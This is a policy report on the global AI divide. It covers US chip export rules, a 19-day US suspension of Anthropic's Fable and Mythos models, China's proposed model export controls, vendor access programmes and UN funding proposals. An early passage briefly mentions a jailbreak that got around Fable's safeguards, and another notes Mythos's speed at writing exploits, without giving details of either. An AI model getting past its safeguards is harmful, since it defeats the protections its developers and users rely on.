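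Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Anthropic says the government presented its evidence only verbally, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

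The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos was available again in early July, but only to some "trusted" American organisations. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

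The order didn't single out poor countries, since it treated a German bank and a Ugandan start-up alike. Price was probably the larger barrier for the start-up. Fable cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. A health worker's question with 1,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output would therefore cost:

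$0.01 + $0.15 = $0.16

At 500 questions a day, that comes to $29,200 a year, compared with $8,760 for Kimi K3.

### China's controls

China has been tightening its own rules. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Rules that took effect on 1 July let Beijing unwind completed deals and block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). China also set up a system for reporting attempts to evade its export controls, for example by sending technology through a third country, the same kind of evasion that worries Washington in Malaysia.

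The talks that Reuters revealed in July went further. The Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said the limits could cover both closed models and more open ones. Two also said the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

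In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) judged that Beijing still hadn't decided how to balance openness and control a month after Xi's speech. Some people had taken Xi's call for open source as a promise that releases would continue, but Webster noted that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable.

In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. They include AI agents, chip design, large computing clusters and top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster then said foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, which let one company's software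 use another's model. The controls would apply to transferring the technology itself or running it on servers abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports.

The same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to publish models openly and license them abroad. It said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks later. But the controls were still only a proposal in late October, and how strict they are will depend on how easily companies can register.

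If Beijing later refuses to register a model, foreigners will still be able to pay to use it but won't be able to download its weights. That would hardly affect a hospital that sends its questions to Moonshot's servers, but it would matter a great deal to Ernest Mwebaze's team in Uganda, who needed Qwen's weights to build Sunflower. The proposal protects foreigners' access to the models but lets Beijing decide whether they can build on them, which is in tension with Xi's call to help the Global South with capacity building.

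### Companies' own limits

Some companies restrict access without a government order. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the general public. In early June about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries belonged to its programme for trusted partners, according to eWeek. Most of the world's roughly 195 countries therefore probably had no organisation in the programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to admit more vetted users but had no clear timeline. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted use of its best hacking-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners.

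These programmes choose organisations rather than countries, but an American bank with a large security department will find it easier to pass the vetting than a small ministry in Malawi whose staff the company has never met.

American AI companies also refuse to serve some countries altogether, including China, Russia and Iran. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to company policy and how much to sanctions. DeepSeek's large market shares in Belarus and Cuba are probably one result of these limits.

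Companies also try to stop competitors from using "distillation" to copy their models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of illicitly copying Claude, according to KrASIA. Beijing calls such accusations "groundless", Ng and Chan reported. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their defences. These defences and American limits on renting chips abroad are delaying Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

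American restrictions could affect developers in Kenya or Nigeria mainly through Chinese open models. These developers don't buy thousands of Nvidia chips, but some of them build on free models from Chinese companies that need such chips. A delay of a few months in releasing those models would do the developers little harm. The harm would be greater if the restrictions made the models permanently worse or persuaded their makers to stop publishing them.

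### Security and fairness

The main argument for restricting the strongest models is that criminals could use them for hacking. According to Axios, Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Many organisations take weeks to install a security update, and a criminal with such a tool could attack them long before they do. Poor countries are especially exposed to such attacks, so they have good reason to want to keep this ability from criminals.

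They also have reason to want the tool themselves. An organisation in the trusted programme can use Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own systems. The ministry in Malawi can't, but it may face attackers who use other models nearly as good. Of all the restrictions, this one probably best fits Xi's complaint about countries that put their own security first. Potkin reports that Chinese officials worry about Washington using Mythos against China itself.

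The case for the chip controls is about military power. The same chips can train a model that marks homework or one that picks targets for missiles, and an exporter cannot know which they will train. American officials also worry about the Chinese and Russian militaries misusing American AI products. It is therefore reasonable for the United States to treat large clusters of chips as a security matter. However, Washington also wants to stay ahead of China in AI generally, including in civilian uses. Xi's term "overstretching" is a fair description of that part of the policy, even though he has obvious reasons to use it.

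China's proposed controls, which would let foreigners use its best models but not download them, could also be meant either to prevent misuse or, just as plausibly, to protect a commercial lead. A company can monitor people who use its model through an API and cut off anyone who tries to hack a bank with it, but it can't do this once they have downloaded the model. Beijing's other discussions, such as those about who may fund Chinese start-ups, suggest that it wants both to prevent misuse and to protect its lead.

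All these restrictions are arguably unfair because countries catch up by mastering imported technology, as South Korea and Taiwan did, rather than by buying finished services. The November rule and the Chinese proposal both make renting easier than owning. A Thai company that rents computing from Amazon gets the same answers from a model as one that owns its chips, but most of the engineering jobs and profits go elsewhere.

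This argument is strongest for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, which have the money and engineers to run their own data centres. Washington requires licences for whole countries because of what some firms in them may have done, while exempting American competitors. A narrower rule could have offered the same exemption to any Thai or Brazilian company that identified its customers and let inspectors in. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so such an exemption could still be added.

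The June order looks worse than the chip rule by the same standard, because the government gave Anthropic so little explanation. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. However, the order did far less lasting damage than the chip rule because it ended within 19 days. China's proposal is the hardest of the three to judge, since there is no publicly known case yet of a model being refused registration.

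### What matters more than restrictions?

| Restriction | Latest known status | Countries it reaches directly |
|---|---|---|
| American chip licences | In force in their present form since 19 November 2026 | China, other embargoed or listed countries, and the five added in November |
| American order on Fable and Mythos | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | All countries, for 19 days |
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5 | Trusted organisations only in July 2026 | Nearly all, especially those with no trusted organisation |
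| China's proposed controls on top models | Proposed in October 2026 | Any country whose developers download these models |

American chip controls do not target most of the countries with the least AI. In Rwanda, for example, shortages of money and electricity are much bigger obstacles than export licences.

Chip controls explain little of the gap in AI use either. The United Arab Emirates have needed American licences for advanced chips for years, yet they lead the world in AI use. Thailand needed no licence before November, but its rate of use in the second quarter was less than a fifth of the Emirates' rate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Emirates have enough money and influence to negotiate for the chips they want. Still, it shows that a wealthy country can overcome a licence requirement and that AI use can stay low without one.

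For developers in the poorest countries, access to free models matters more, though a Chinese ban on new releases would hurt them only gradually.

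## What other ways of closing the gap are on offer?

CNA's analysts traced Xi's warning to the harm China suffered from falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. The Qing government bought modern warships from Germany and Britain in the 1880s, but Japan, which had gone much further in reforming its navy and economy, sank or captured most of China's main fleet in 1894 and 1895. If AI is similar, buying it won't be enough for countries that lack the skills and institutions to use it.

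Besides China's offers, developing countries can turn to the United States, the United Nations or their own budgets. The United States has agreed to sell a great deal of computing power, but its biggest recent deals are with rich countries. The UN's proposals would suit the poorest countries best, but in July it was still working out how its fund would operate. National plans give governments the most control, though few developing countries can afford one on the scale of India's or Brazil's.

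### What do developing countries ask for?

President Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI, and that states needed institutional capacity as well as digital infrastructure, according to China Daily. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a similar demand at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that ended on 23 November 2026. She wanted all countries to be free to build and test AI systems as well as use them, on their own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Testing probably costs the least of the three. A health ministry that can try out a diagnostic assistant on its own patients' records doesn't have to rely on the seller's claims about how well it works.

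In Shanghai, Hun Manet of Cambodia called for an open, "multi-aligned" system that lets countries cooperate across regions and political systems, and said AI should not be a source of geopolitical rivalry. Thailand's Anutin praised Xi's foresight and the initiative to create WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, but Thailand didn't sign the founding agreement that week.

The two leaders' countries had fought on their shared border in late 2025, and the truce was still fragile. KrASIA reports that Chinese state media presented Beijing's dealings with both men as part of its efforts to settle the dispute. As a prime minister who needs China's help with the border, Anutin has reasons to be polite about its AI policy, so his praise is weak evidence of what Thailand thinks of the offer.

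### Plans of their own

India's national AI programme shows what a large developing country can do for itself. The government is spending its $1.25 billion on Nvidia chips, a national computing platform and research centres, according to Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作*, a third Fudan University report for the July conference, this one on cooperation among the BRICS countries. In 2025 the Indian government said it was renting out chips at about 65 rupees an hour, or roughly 75 American cents. A start-up that used 64 of them for 30 days would pay:

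64 chips × 720 hours × $0.75 ≈ $35,000

The same number of hours would cost about $104,000 at $2.26 an hour, the lowest commercial rent quoted earlier for Nvidia's B300. The B300 is faster than most of India's chips, so the real saving is smaller, but the subsidy still makes serious computing affordable for a small company. The scheme has 38,000 chips, or about one for every 38,000 Indians.

The programme relies heavily on American companies. It uses Nvidia's chips, and India has joint laboratories with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that give start-ups and researchers computing power. Jiang and colleagues also report that training centres run with Google, Amazon and other companies have helped millions of people learn digital skills. That is far more than the 5,000 places Xi pledged, although "digital skills" can mean much less than a course in AI.

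Brazil wants to use its $4 billion plan to build data centres and make memory chips domestically. The Chinese company Longsys has invested 859 million yuan (about $127 million) in expanding a São Paulo plant that packages and tests such chips. Microsoft and IBM work with Brazil to run free courses in digital literacy and AI engineering for disadvantaged people. Jiang and colleagues give budgets and project descriptions for Brazil but no results, so it's too early to tell whether the money is building a Brazilian industry or mostly attracting foreign companies.

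The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, though this is a target rather than committed money. A more modest agreement that South Africa has been discussing with the African Union may be more useful in the near term. Countries would recognise each other's data rules, so a company that had met the rules in one country could work in another without starting again. This would help African firms reach a market large enough to justify building something.

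Ethiopia shows what a poor country can do and what holds it back. Its national AI institute and agriculture ministry feed drone data and freely available images from America's Landsat satellites into a model that monitors crops, predicts harvests and identifies pests. But only about 55% of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022. According to Jiang and colleagues, Ethiopia is the only BRICS member without near-universal access.

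The BRICS countries also have trouble helping one another. China opened a BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation in 2024, two years before Xi promised the group an "application" centre. But sanctions make it harder for Russian and Iranian researchers to work with colleagues abroad, and big differences in language hinder joint projects. Several members, including Brazil, India and Russia, also want to lead.

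Language models are easier to share. Singapore's government put S$70 million into a programme for Southeast Asian languages in 2023, and its SEA-LION models are free to download. A developer in Cambodia can therefore start with a model that already handles some Khmer. The SEA-LION team has built versions on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so it can change suppliers and still use the text it has collected.

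### Dealing with both powers

Many governments, like the SEA-LION team, take technology from both sides. Indonesia is working with both Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud on local data centres, according to Jiang and colleagues, and is a founding member of WAICO. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria among the "swing states" with strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

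Hedging works best for countries with big markets. If Microsoft raises its prices in Indonesia, the government can threaten to move work to Alibaba, and Microsoft would risk losing some 280 million potential users. Dominica's market is too small for such a threat to carry much weight. Hedging also costs money, because engineers have to learn two systems and keep data in a format that both can read. Without this work, a ministry may be unable to leave either supplier.

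Washington can also make hedging harder. Its November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, among others, unless the recipient is an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The rule makes it more likely that importers will see American attempts at long-term partnership as coercive, as the Institute for Progress had warned they might.

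### What is the United States selling?

The Trump administration's main offer is a programme, created by executive order in July 2025, to export complete AI systems. The Commerce Department has renamed it from the American AI Exports Program to the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". One of its stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

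Groups of companies, called consortia, apply to have their package added to a government-backed "menu" for foreign buyers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each package has to cover five layers:

- chips, servers, networks, cloud services and other hardware
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
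- security for the models and systems
- applications, in health care, farming or education for example

An American company must lead each consortium, and American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, can't take part even as local subcontractors. The department also rules out open-weight models developed by such companies. A package for Uganda therefore couldn't include Qwen, the Alibaba model that Ugandans adapted to make Sunflower. It is less clear whether the package could include Sunflower itself.

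In exceptional cases, the programme lets a developing country's own companies have a larger role. A Brazilian firm could supply the AI model in a package for Brazil if the Commerce Department decided that this was in America's national interest. But the firm could be the main model supplier only at home, and not in Mozambique or Angola, where people also speak Portuguese and a Brazilian model might work well.

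The selection rules favour markets with proven demand where American support could tip a buyer away from Chinese technology. This makes commercial sense, but it puts Indonesia ahead of Malawi. The poorest countries most lack training, energy and internet connections, which applicants may include in their packages but don't have to.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, and on 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). A second route opened on 30 November for groups of companies pursuing a particular deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This should suit hedging governments better, since they could buy American computing power without American applications.

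### Who is buying, and what does it cost?

No foreign buyer of a package seems to have come forward yet. Selection gives a consortium help with marketing, faster review of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), but it guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. A buyer would presumably pay a commercial price, perhaps with American credit.

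Credit helps with the upfront cost. A government that borrowed $5.5 million at 6% interest to buy ten of the $550,000 servers described earlier would pay about $750,000 a year for ten years. But it would probably want newer chips long before the last payment.

The biggest recent American deal is with Qatar, one of the world's richest countries. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips there through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, QAI, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The department attached conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks. It did not describe the deal as part of the export programme, but the deal shows the kind of country that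 can afford American hardware on this scale.

Qatar has about 3 million people, so QAI's allowance alone is roughly one chip for every 30 residents, though Qatar may buy fewer than the authorisation permits. The United States had already approved the sale of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If China counts these Gulf states as part of the Global South, American exports are narrowing the gap in compute between North and South while widening it within the South.

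*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026), published before the department had chosen any companies, criticised the export programme and argued that the administration should use it as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first list of companies doesn't show which the programme will do, but Salesforce, which is on it, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A programme that mostly helped such companies sell to the kinds of customers they already have would do little for countries they now ignore. It could do more if Washington paid for the optional training and electricity in places where no company expects a profit.

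The United States also leads an alliance, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for chips and AI. George Chen of The Asia Group told Fortune (2026) that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to it.

### What can the UN add?

The UN has few chips to offer, but it can give poor countries a say in the rules. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents an annual report at the Dialogue and delivered its first in July, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

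UN Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The shared evidence may be especially useful to small countries. Washington and Beijing can each pay hundreds of specialists to study a new model, but a small foreign ministry might have one official for all of technology policy. Without an independent source, that official has to rely on what the companies or the big powers say.

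Neither body can make a government or company do anything. Guterres wants to go further. In Bridgetown on 23 November, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that others can learn from them.

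The timetable is ambitious. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The United States may resist, since Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI. A risk framework also would not by itself narrow the AI divide. It could spare a poor country from testing every foreign model itself, but the country would still need engineers to adapt the models.

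### A fund without much money

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI to help countries build AI capacity. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, governments asked him to examine voluntary ways of paying for this work. His July 2025 report considered how to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a $3 billion target for the fund, which would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", according to the United Nations.

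He called this less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon. American companies attracted as much private AI investment in about four days of 2025. Shared equally among 130 developing countries, the money would come to:

$3 billion ÷ 130 ≈ $23 million each

That would buy about 42 eight-chip servers at $550,000 each, or 336 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. This is tiny compared with Qatar's allowance. But it is five times the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running its Kimi K3 model as a service, so it would be a real start for a country with almost no computing power of its own. Most countries would do better to buy fewer chips and train more people.

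The fund's problem is that contributions are voluntary. In July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. There doesn't seem to be a published total of pledges to compare with the $3 billion. Technology companies might gain from more customers in poor countries, as Guterres argues, but each would gain nearly as much if its competitors paid instead.

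A UN network for AI capacity building has got further, probably because it requires less of countries. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for it. Participants in the Bridgetown summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which governments, companies and philanthropies would fund jointly. This is the same idea as sharing chips through WAICO, but a Caribbean pool could have a Caribbean operator. Its users would then depend less on the goodwill of Beijing or Washington, although the chips would still have to come from abroad.

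### How do the offers compare?

| Route | What it supplies | Scale so far | Who pays | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's pledges and WAICO | Short courses, weather warnings and a voice in WAICO; computing services promised | 5,000 places over five years; MAZU in eight countries; 38 founding members | Mostly China, it seems | Chinese platforms and perhaps standards |
| Chinese open models | Models | Free to download for anyone with suitable hardware | Developers pay for training, users for hardware | Future releases |
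| American export packages | Compute, models, security and applications; training and power optional | 33 consortia, no known buyer | Buyers, perhaps with American loans | American suppliers and export licences |
| American chip deals in the Gulf | Compute | Up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028 | Gulf states and American companies | American licences and security terms |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | A voice in rules, shared evidence | Open to all member states | Mostly UN member states | Very little, but no power to enforce |
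| Proposed UN fund | Skills, data and compute | $3 billion sought | Voluntary donors | Donors' continued support |
| National plans | Compute, skills and some models | India $1.25 billion, Brazil $4 billion | The countries' taxpayers | Imported chips and foreign cloud companies |
| Proposed regional chip pools | Compute | No budget yet | Governments, companies and philanthropies | Imported chips and the host country |

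None of these routes supplies much electricity, which AI needs to work. The largest effort to provide it in Africa is a plan by the World Bank and the African Development Bank to connect 300 million people by 2030. It isn't an AI programme, but for a village clinic without power, it may do more to make AI useful than anything in the table.

Countries can also combine several offers. Tanzania's health ministry, for example, could adapt a Chinese open model to Swahili, rent computing power from an American cloud company, send officials on courses in China and check all its suppliers' claims against the UN panel's reports. It would then depend less on any one supplier than if it bought a complete system. But the ministry would need staff who could combine these parts, and governments without such staff are the most likely to buy everything from a single supplier.
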